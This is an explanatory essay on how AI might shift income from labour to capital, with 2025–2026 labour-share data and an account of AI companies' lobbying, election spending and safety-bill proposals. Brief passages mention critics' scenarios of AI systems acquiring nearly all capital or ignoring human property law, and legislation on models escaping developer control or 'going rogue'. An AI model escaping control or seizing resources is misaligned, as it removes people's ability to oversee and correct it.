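The basic model has one representative household, which supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. If wages collapsed, the household would still grow richer, because its income from capital would rise by more than its wages fell. Whether real people would also grow richer depends on how much capital they own.

Trammell and Patel report that the wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public stock that US households hold. The next 9% own 39%, and the poorest 50% own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or more debts than assets. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorest 50%, and a modest house gains little value from automation because it plays no part in making chips, robots or energy.

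The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every form of capital paid the same return, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

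Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing from there, because some people save more than others. If one of two equally rich families saves 80% of its investment income and the other saves 40%, the first will be twice as rich as the second after about 36 years at a return of 5% a year. At 30%, which a fully automated economy might offer, this would take about seven years. In the past, rising wages and falling returns on capital would have narrowed such gaps.

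The rich can also earn higher returns. Large investors can afford better advice, and they can buy into young companies before the public can. Trammell and Patel give the example of xAI, in which the sultan of Oman could invest but an American with an ordinary retirement account could not. The share of US corporate capital in private companies rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time of their essay. They attribute this rise to the growing importance of unpatented know-how and other assets that outsiders find hard to value.

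This has partly changed. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, raised a record $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic broke that record in November by raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). So even the most sought-after AI companies still seek money from public investors. But a private funding round had already valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May (Anthropic, 2026), so most of the growth in its value so far went to founders, staff and private investors. Ordinary savers got a small part of that growth through shares in listed companies that had invested in Anthropic.

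Inheritance would also matter more. Today most people save from their wages, so they can build some wealth even if they inherit little. Without wages, children's wealth would depend on how much their parents owned and how much of it they passed on, and a family that spent its fortune could not rebuild it by working.

Poor countries would face a similar problem. They have caught up with rich ones by importing equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive. If labour no longer mattered, each country's income would depend on the capital it started with. Natural resources would help little, since they earn only about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own many of them.

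### Replies to Trammell and Patel

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will approach 100%. For it to do so, either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital would have to keep growing without limit relative to labour. The second condition is hard to meet because investors stop adding machines once the return no longer covers both depreciation and the reward savers want for waiting.

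Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, every additional machine must earn at least 33% a year, however many already exist. If new machines would earn less, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income. Albrecht also argues that the global capital tax that Trammell and Patel recommend would hurt workers.

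Albrecht is right that a rising capital share could level off before it reaches 100%, and that the rise might take decades. But even a share of 75% would be a drastic change. If people then owned all capital as unequally as American households own listed shares, the wealthiest tenth would receive about 70% of national income from capital alone.

Other critics think the essay isn't radical enough. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees that extreme inequality follows from the essay's premises. But he objects to the premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, such as that humans remain the main owners of capital and that governments keep enforcing human property rights after machines surpass people at everything. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects AI systems to end up with nearly all the capital. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter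 Stratechery, finds it odd to imagine AI with such abilities still obeying the property law of 2025.

These objections weaken the essay as a forecast of who will own galaxies in a thousand years, which is how Patel advertised it. They weaken its account of the coming decades less, because people will still own the companies and courts will still enforce their claims.

### What the data for 2025 and 2026 show

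In the third quarter of 2026, US workers in businesses outside farming received 52.7% of output, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the early 1950s they received about 65%, according to Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed. A wider measure, based on Commerce Department data, put pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income. By that measure, 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The two figures differ partly because the bureau's includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work.

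Over the year to that quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4% and hourly pay, after inflation, rose by 0.7%. Wages also grow more slowly than output in the table when s is 2. But many things other than AI can produce this pattern, and the share began falling long before AI could do office work.

By 2022 the labour share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression, according to a review by the economist Loukas Karabarbounis that Jayakumar (2026) quotes in *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay*. The review discusses technology, globalisation, rising profit margins and greater market concentration. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Audoly, Guerin and colleagues, 2026) found that the fall since the pandemic resembled earlier ones, both in how it followed the business cycle and in the part played by shifts of activity between industries. Audoly told S&P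 Global (2026) that the share seemed to be falling in all industries. If AI were the main cause, the fall would probably be concentrated in the industries that use it most.

Part of the decline in the labour share may reflect how income is recorded. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein describes research by Zidar and Zwick on doctors, consultants and other owners who work in their own firms. Tax changes gave many of them a reason to report their earnings as profit instead of pay, and Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the decline to this. Customs duties also count towards the value of what businesses produce but go to the government, so a rise in duties lowers the labour share even if employers keep none of the money. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, corrects for the recent surge in duties and finds no decline since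 the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

AI could also lower the labour share without replacing any workers. When data centre owners pay Nvidia far more for a chip than it costs to make, the difference counts as capital income. If such profits drove the labour share to a record low, that would be evidence of market power, and competition could reverse it.

Employment data are more direct evidence of whether AI is replacing people. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report on white-collar jobs by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that prepares workers for AI. The report found that the United States had about 31.9 million such jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest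 of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

The report found that companies had never hired these people, rather than laying them off. Such a change would be largely absent from unemployment figures and news of redundancies. It would also mainly affect young people, who could lose the routine work through which people learn a profession. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for beginners in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share had hardly changed.

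That contrast is the best evidence here that AI is affecting hiring, but it doesn't show that AI caused the whole gap. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and to companies that hired too many people during the pandemic. Technology firms, for instance, used AI heavily but had also hired many people in 2021. Employment started to fall in April 2023, when chatbots made frequent errors and could not carry out long tasks by themselves, which also counts against AI as the only cause. The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old rate.

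Companies' own reports suggest that AI has had a modest effect so far. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. If most employers see no effect on profit, it seems unlikely that AI has already moved a large part of national income to them. But the 37% is a share of companies, not of profits, so large gains at a few firms could be missed. It is also a poor measure of gains to the companies that sell AI and chips.

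The data therefore don't establish that AI has lowered the labour share, but they aren't very reassuring either. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, workers prosper until machines can do more than four-fifths of all tasks, so early on the economy would look much like one where wages would rise forever.

### Reasons the shift could be milder

People may reserve some tasks for humans, and those tasks could become very well paid. Suppose a household spends $90 on things that machines can make and $10 on care from other people. If machine-made goods become 90% cheaper and the household buys three times as many, it spends $27 on them. Even if the price of care stays the same, care rises from 10% of the household's spending to 27%, and the household has $63 left to bid for more care. Trammell and Patel agree that the labour share could rise in such a world. Korinek and Suh find the same for "nostalgic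 jobs", such as priest and judge, which society might reserve for people even if machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages keep growing after full automation becomes technically possible.

The argument depends on how people spend. If the household bought ten times as many machine-made goods, it would spend $90 on them again and have only the original $10 left for care. Pay can also fall in jobs that survive, if customers accept a machine's version as a reasonable alternative. People have accepted recorded music and cash machines, but they still pay to watch human chess players, even though a phone could beat them. It is unknown how many workers the preference for humans could support.

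There are more ordinary grounds for optimism about the next decade. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion* that the US economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, especially in healthcare, construction and management. However, about 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

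Workers also own capital through pension funds and retirement accounts, and citizens own some through public funds such as Norway's, so high returns would help them too. A worker whose savings equal two years' pay would receive a tenth of a year's pay annually at a 5% return, and three-fifths at 30%. Such returns could make up for much of the lost wages of people near the end of a career, but they would not help the quarter of Americans without wealth or 20-year-olds who cannot find work.

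If AI makes most goods far cheaper, a small pension or a modest transfer could buy a comfortable life, and Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could pay for this for everyone. Some prices would not fall, however. For instance, Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), expects good homes in good locations to become extremely valuable. Cheap goods also don't help people who have no income, so this argument assumes that a government or a charity will give them some.

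### From wealth to political power

If everyone could live comfortably, it might not matter that a few people owned most of the world. The economist Tom Holden, replying to Trammell and Patel, argued that consumption matters rather than ownership. Mowshowitz would happily let others own galaxies in return for a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, provided the political system was stable.

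That proviso is hard to meet, because money not spent on consumption can still buy influence. The investor Paul Graham wrote that the rational fear about inequality is that the rich will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy up the news media. He used to be able to say that technology billionaires didn't do such things, but now he thinks this is true only of most of them. The sums they have are also growing. The $180 million that the AI industry gave to political groups before the 2026 midterms was about 0.2% of what Anthropic raised in its stock market listing.

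Owners of capital can put pressure on a government without giving anyone money, by investing elsewhere. Trammell and Patel consider an investor who has equal amounts of capital in two countries and sends all new investment to the friendlier one. At a return of 5%, the friendlier country has twice as much of the capital as the other after about a decade. At 100%, this takes less than a year, so a government that displeased its investors would see the consequences well before the next election. Workers can make a similar threat today by going on strike, but they would lose that power if employers no longer needed them. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that those already in power would then become harder to displace.

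Trammell and Patel see one political advantage in the shift. Redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and voters consider inherited income less deserved than wages. The economist Paul Novosad suspects that public support for a generous welfare state is already declining. People without wages or capital would depend on that support, while the largest owners would have a strong reason to resist paying for welfare, and plenty of money to do so.

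## How do AI companies influence the rules that govern them, and does it work?

Wealth protects its owners politically only if they can turn it into favourable rules. AI companies and their investors spent heavily on lobbyists and elections in 2026. They easily got officials to listen, but their side lost most of the contested general elections they spent money on. Congress also did not pass the federal law that their largest political network wanted.

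### Why industries often get the rules they want

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler treated regulation as something an industry can acquire. The state can give companies subsidies, fixed prices and protection from new competitors. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can offer both. Part of Stigler's evidence came from the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks took their freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. States with more trucks per farm worker tended to allow heavier trucks.

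Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains how an industry can defeat the public even though the public has far more votes. Suppose a rule would cost five AI companies $100 million a year each and save 250 million people $4 a year each. The public would gain $1 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But each company would pay $10 million to stop the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an evening to campaign for $4, especially since they would get the $4 anyway if others got the rule passed. Five companies can also easily notice if one of them isn't contributing.

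Industry can lose even if Olson's argument is right. If a policy imposes large costs on a small group outside the industry, that group also has a reason to organise. Companies that want different rules may also spend against each other. Both happened in the United States in 2026.

Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of research on regulatory capture distinguished two meanings of the term. In the narrow sense, a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that supervises it. In the broad sense, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, special interests affect "state intervention in any of its forms". The broad sense covers legislatures as well as agencies, and weak rules as well as strict ones that shut out competitors. But it would also include a company persuading a ministry to drop a bad rule.

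*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and results from the industry's influence. A good law that a company requested therefore isn't capture. Both conditions are hard to check. Experts interviewed for the paper named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only one of them, preventing harm, came up in most interviews.

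### The channels of influence

Those experts took part in 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
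|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, testify and meet officials | 13 |
| Academic research | Fund researchers and supply them with compute | 10 |
| Information | Choose what to disclose and what to withhold | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media | Sponsor articles and events | 7 |
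| Donations and gifts | Support politicians or their campaigns | 4 |

AI companies use lobbying to get a hearing from politicians. Industry employed 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, and one interviewee said that politicians who refuse to meet lobbyists seem to be snubbing them. Companies can also influence officials earlier, by setting the agenda. If officials already believe that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, they will think most rules would do too much harm, even before anyone has drafted them. Companies can also publish voluntary safety policies that legislators then use as a starting point. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics.

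Officials need technical help, so it is hard to judge the expertise that companies offer them. Developers know far more than governments about their training data and their models' failures. They can publicise the uses that make them look good and keep quiet about the rest. One interviewee pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

Former government employees are valuable to companies for similar reasons. Cédric O, a former senior French official who had been critical of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have covered Mistral. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The second seat is evidence of better access,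 but not that Microsoft gained anything from it. The interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in AI policy, though several expected them to matter more once there were rules to interpret.

Companies can influence research by finding academics who already agree with them and paying for their posts, conferences or computing. Officials may come to share technology executives' outlook without any payment, because they admire the executives or have spent years at the same events. Many interviewees doubted that any specific reform could prevent this.

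The table shows how many experts thought each channel was important, not whether it changed any laws. The sample was small and not random, and much influence happens in private, where most interviewees could not see it. The low figure for donations is also out of date because the large AI super PACs did not exist in early 2024, although one interviewee predicted that donations would become important.

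Most interviewees didn't think the industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding from their work that it had. Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation to affect competition.

### What companies tell regulators

Before a US agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite public comments and consider them. An industry with better information could exploit this by sending regulators more technical material than they or its opponents can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in responses to 40 federal requests for comment on AI. After removing very short comments and mass mailings, they kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited.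 About a fifth of what the model extracted did not match what human readers had marked, so small differences mean little.

The large differences were the opposite of what a theory of flooding would predict. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Trade association comments of the same length cited 1.7 times as many, and those from government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited 2.2 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

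Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for 55% of all self-citations, only 10 were businesses. But when businesses did cite themselves, 64% of the works were preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

This is good evidence that companies aren't using public comments to bury regulators in research. It also fits the interviews, in which nine experts mentioned companies controlling information and only one mentioned companies supplying too much. But the comments may still influence regulators. A company that has already met the agency's staff has less need to cite research, and regulators may trust a leading developer's unsupported statement more than a charity's heavily cited one. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments had an effect, because many of the requests had not yet led to a rule.

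Research on other industries gives mixed answers. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court. So a company may not have changed a final rule even if the rule mentions its comment repeatedly.

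### What the money was for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an article by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The figure leaves out Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and it combines spending by companies that disagree about regulation. The companies also had more to lobby about, since members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI.

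More money went to elections, but the totals measure different things. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on such money, counted $180 million, including gifts to groups that don't disclose their donors. Stan reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races, across 68 seats. Some of the rest was never meant for candidates, such as the $20 million Anthropic gave to Public First Action on condition that the group use it to educate the public about AI policy.

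Leading the Future, the largest network, wanted one national framework that would override state laws. The industry argues that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Leading the Future's Anthropic-backed rival, Public First, defended state laws. The two groups' positions were closer than their campaigns suggested, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Both supported some regulation, and Public First Action's head, Brad Carson, accepted that a comprehensive federal law could replace state ones. Much of the dispute was therefore about how strict a federal law should be if it was to override state laws.

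New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, brought the two networks into conflict. Before it became law, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Leading the Future supported the weaker version but still spent more than $8.1 million to keep Alex Bores, who had pushed for the stronger one, out of Congress. Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

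Leading the Future gained little from Bores's defeat if it wanted a friendlier member of Congress. But one observer in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) argued before the vote that a single junior member would hardly affect federal law, and that the spending was largely a message to other candidates considering taking a position on AI regulation.

The advertisements often had little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate in Texas. The advertisement called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned technology investment only as a way to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination. His victory is almost no evidence of what Texans think of AI regulation, but the group's support may make him more willing to listen to it.

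### What happened on 3 November

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face theirs. A super PAC can achieve such a record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and a model for the AI networks. Fairshake advertised a success rate of roughly 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

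In July, Leading the Future still had about $31 million, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that its biggest spending might still be ahead. But the super PAC spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

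The network's candidate lost the competitive race on which it spent the most. It supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that the network spent $4.8 million on the race, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports nearly $4.1 million. Another AI group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, backed losing Republicans in Senate races in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. Public First opposed a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost, but a Republican it had supported in an Alabama primary also lost.

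White also found that crypto and AI groups together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. This is weak evidence about AI money, because more than $64 million of the total was crypto money in a single Ohio race.

The advertising may have helped even the candidates who lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. A candidate who gains two points from advertising still loses after starting four points behind. The results do show that the industry's spending could not overcome a strong national swing, and that its support had become something opponents could use against a candidate.

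On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Gallup had already found that 70% of Americans opposed building them in their own area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. Olson's argument helps explain why the opposition was so effective. A data centre mostly harms its neighbours, who can easily find one another and need only vote to act on a ballot measure. A rule that makes developers report safety tests has no similar local group to defend it. The measures are therefore a poor guide to how much resistance companies would meet if they tried to weaken such a rule.

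Sledge found that the networks had spent most of their primary money on competitive races. Their retreat from such races after the backlash doesn't mean they gave up on influence. A donation to a candidate in a safe seat can earn the goodwill of someone who is certain to vote on AI bills, even though it can't change who wins. If goodwill was the aim, the money may have been better spent on safe seats than in South Carolina.

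### The delay to Europe's AI Act

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, doesn't run for election, so companies can't influence it with campaign money and rely more on meetings and arguments. Wei and colleagues cite a figure that 77% of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. During negotiations over the AI Act, companies tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the amount of compute at which the law would treat a model as advanced.

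After the Act passed in 2024, many companies tried to get it postponed. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, but that November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law.

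Critics see this as regulatory capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 patterns of corporate influence and looked for them in 100 articles about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases, and claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. They also note that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, went from calling for simplification to openly advocating deregulation in October 2025. Their count is evidence that the industry's arguments were widespread, but it can't establish that those arguments changed the Commission's mind. Von der Leyen could have been worried about Europe's weak growth even without lobbying.

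Delay also had a practical reason. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that they complied with the Act, but the standards were late. In early 2024, an EU think tank employee whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that some companies might be slowing the standards bodies deliberately. If so, the industry helped create the problem that justified the delay. This was one person's suspicion, and confirming it would require records of who held up which committee, and why.

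### Did it change policy?

Access is the easiest kind of influence to prove, because lobbying registers and officials' calendars record some of it, and AI companies clearly have plenty. They have also had some success in setting the agenda. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader at the time, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". That was Leading the Future's central demand, although Republicans who dislike regulation may have wanted it without the industry's prompting.

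The companies have done worse when legislators had to vote. Republicans in Congress tried several times to override state AI laws and failed each time. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one such provision from a budget bill. State politicians could also defy the industry's allies. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Fiefia made AI super PAC money a campaign issue and won a seat in the state Senate.

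Congress's failure to pass a comprehensive AI law is weak evidence that the companies' lobbying worked. The outcome is good for a company that wants few rules, but Congress fails to pass most bills, including many that no one lobbies against. For Leading the Future, inaction was also a partial defeat because it left the state laws in force.

The crypto industry's experience suggests that campaign money can work better than this. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, and Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. If AI money works the same way, its effects may not appear until the new Congress starts voting in 2027. But few voters have strong feelings about stablecoins, so legislators could please donors at little political risk. AI now attracts far more attention, and money probably has less influence when voters are watching. It may still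 strongly influence technical provisions that few voters will hear about, such as the definition of a reportable incident.

Deterrence would be harder to detect than any of this, because a legislator who dropped an AI bill after seeing what happened to Bores would leave no vote to count. Secrecy also makes influence harder to see. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

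To prove influence, researchers would need to show that officials acted differently because of what a company did. As the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued, it isn't enough to show that a rule suits the company. For example, Leading the Future liked the changes to the RAISE Act, but Hochul may have wanted New York's law to match California's for reasons of her own. Drafts, emails and meeting records could show whether a company had influence, for instance if its wording appeared in the bill soon after a meeting.

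Without such documents, researchers could compare legislators:

effect = (change among legislators whom a super PAC backed) − (change among similar legislators whom it ignored)

Suppose support for overriding state laws rises from 40% to 55% among the candidates a super PAC backed and from 40% to 50% among the others. The estimated effect of its backing is the difference between the two increases, 5 percentage points. That estimate would be too high if the super PAC had picked candidates who were already moving towards its position, and it has a strong incentive to pick them.

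Researchers could use Bores's defeat to get around this problem. In late June, some members of Congress still faced a primary, while others had already won theirs. Primary dates, which the super PAC did not choose, determined who was in which group. If members who still faced a primary became less willing to sponsor AI bills than those who didn't, fear of the industry's money would be a likely reason. To call this capture, researchers would also have to show that the abandoned bills would have served the public.

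## Is AI companies' support for safety rules a form of capture?

Leading the Future spent its money to hold regulation back. Anthropic asks governments to regulate it, and critics accuse it of capture as well. They suspect that Anthropic, as a large developer, wants safety rules because they would hurt smaller rivals more. Its defenders think it wants them because its executives believe the technology is dangerous. Either motive could lead a company to make the same request, so the request is weak evidence of which side is right, and the contents of the proposed rules are better evidence.

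### Why a company might want regulation

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $10 million a year for risk assessments, audits and lawyers. That is 20% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 million a year and 0.02% for one that takes in $50 billion. If both would otherwise keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the small company goes from a $5 million profit to a $5 million loss, while the large one's profit falls from $5 billion to $4.99 billion. The large company could even gain from the law if enough rivals left the market. Raising its prices by 0.02% without losing sales would recover the $10 million, and any larger increase would leave it with more profit than before.

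Something like this happened to American toymakers. Mattel recalled millions of toys in 2007, some because of lead paint, and in 2008 Congress required makers of children's products to pay for independent safety tests. Regulators then let Mattel use its own laboratories, while a workshop that made a few hundred wooden toys had to pay an outside laboratory. In 2011 Congress eased the testing rules for small producers.

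A rule can also shut out rivals by requiring something they cannot do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that developers of open-weight models often can't monitor what people do with downloaded copies. A duty to monitor users would be an ordinary expense for a developer that runs its models on its own servers, but it might force an open-weight developer to stop publishing its models. Some critics believe this is the purpose of the safety campaign, according to *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026). *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

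Anthropic does have this motive, since cheap open-weight models put pressure on its prices. But compliance costs are a small part of what keeps newcomers out of frontier AI. For a company that must spend $1 billion to develop a competitive model, $10 million in compliance costs adds only 1%. The capture argument is much stronger for rules that also cover small developers or companies that adapt someone else's model, and it fails if the law exempts them.

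### What the companies asked for in 2026

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He later summarised the essay's three requests in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): AI companies should give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments should work with the industry to control the pace of development, and the United States should seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Only the export controls plainly weaken competitors, in this case Chinese ones, though the US government also has military reasons for them.

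A joint slowdown is legally risky because competitors who agree to hold back production usually break antitrust law. AI companies therefore asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business jargon, a moat is anything that protects a company from competition. The Patriot Post's opinion piece *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

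The suspicion of capture is reasonable even if the companies are sincere. Suppose three developers each spend $10 billion on a new model every six months because they fear falling behind. If they agree to release one a year instead, each saves $10 billion a year and none loses customers to the others, but customers wait longer for better models. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this agreement from a cartel, whatever its effect on safety. A government could avoid the problem by setting the pace, because the companies would not need to agree on one among themselves. Ball suggests that rivals could likewise share safety information through a government agency or an authorised private body without breaking antitrust law.

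On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them and create a board committee to review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Nobody can enforce it in court (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*), although, according to its text, Congress might later turn its steps into law.

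The accord is poor evidence that large companies want rules that burden small ones, because it places no new duties on companies that didn't sign it. It fits better with the opposite suspicion, that voluntary promises help companies put off binding law. But the accord didn't keep regulators away. The next day the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, opened an inquiry into the risks that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies pose to consumers. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called it the first major US regulatory action since reports of AI systems going rogue. The inquiry may lead to nothing, but together with the "moat-digging" remark it suggests that the companies had not captured these agencies.

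### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's plan

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

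The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it.

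Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, independent evaluators would check developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but not state laws on child safety or civil rights.

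Safety advocates mostly compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI. But the FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators and license them, while Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

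Anthropic defended the draft as a version of policies the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But after the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs admitted that the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

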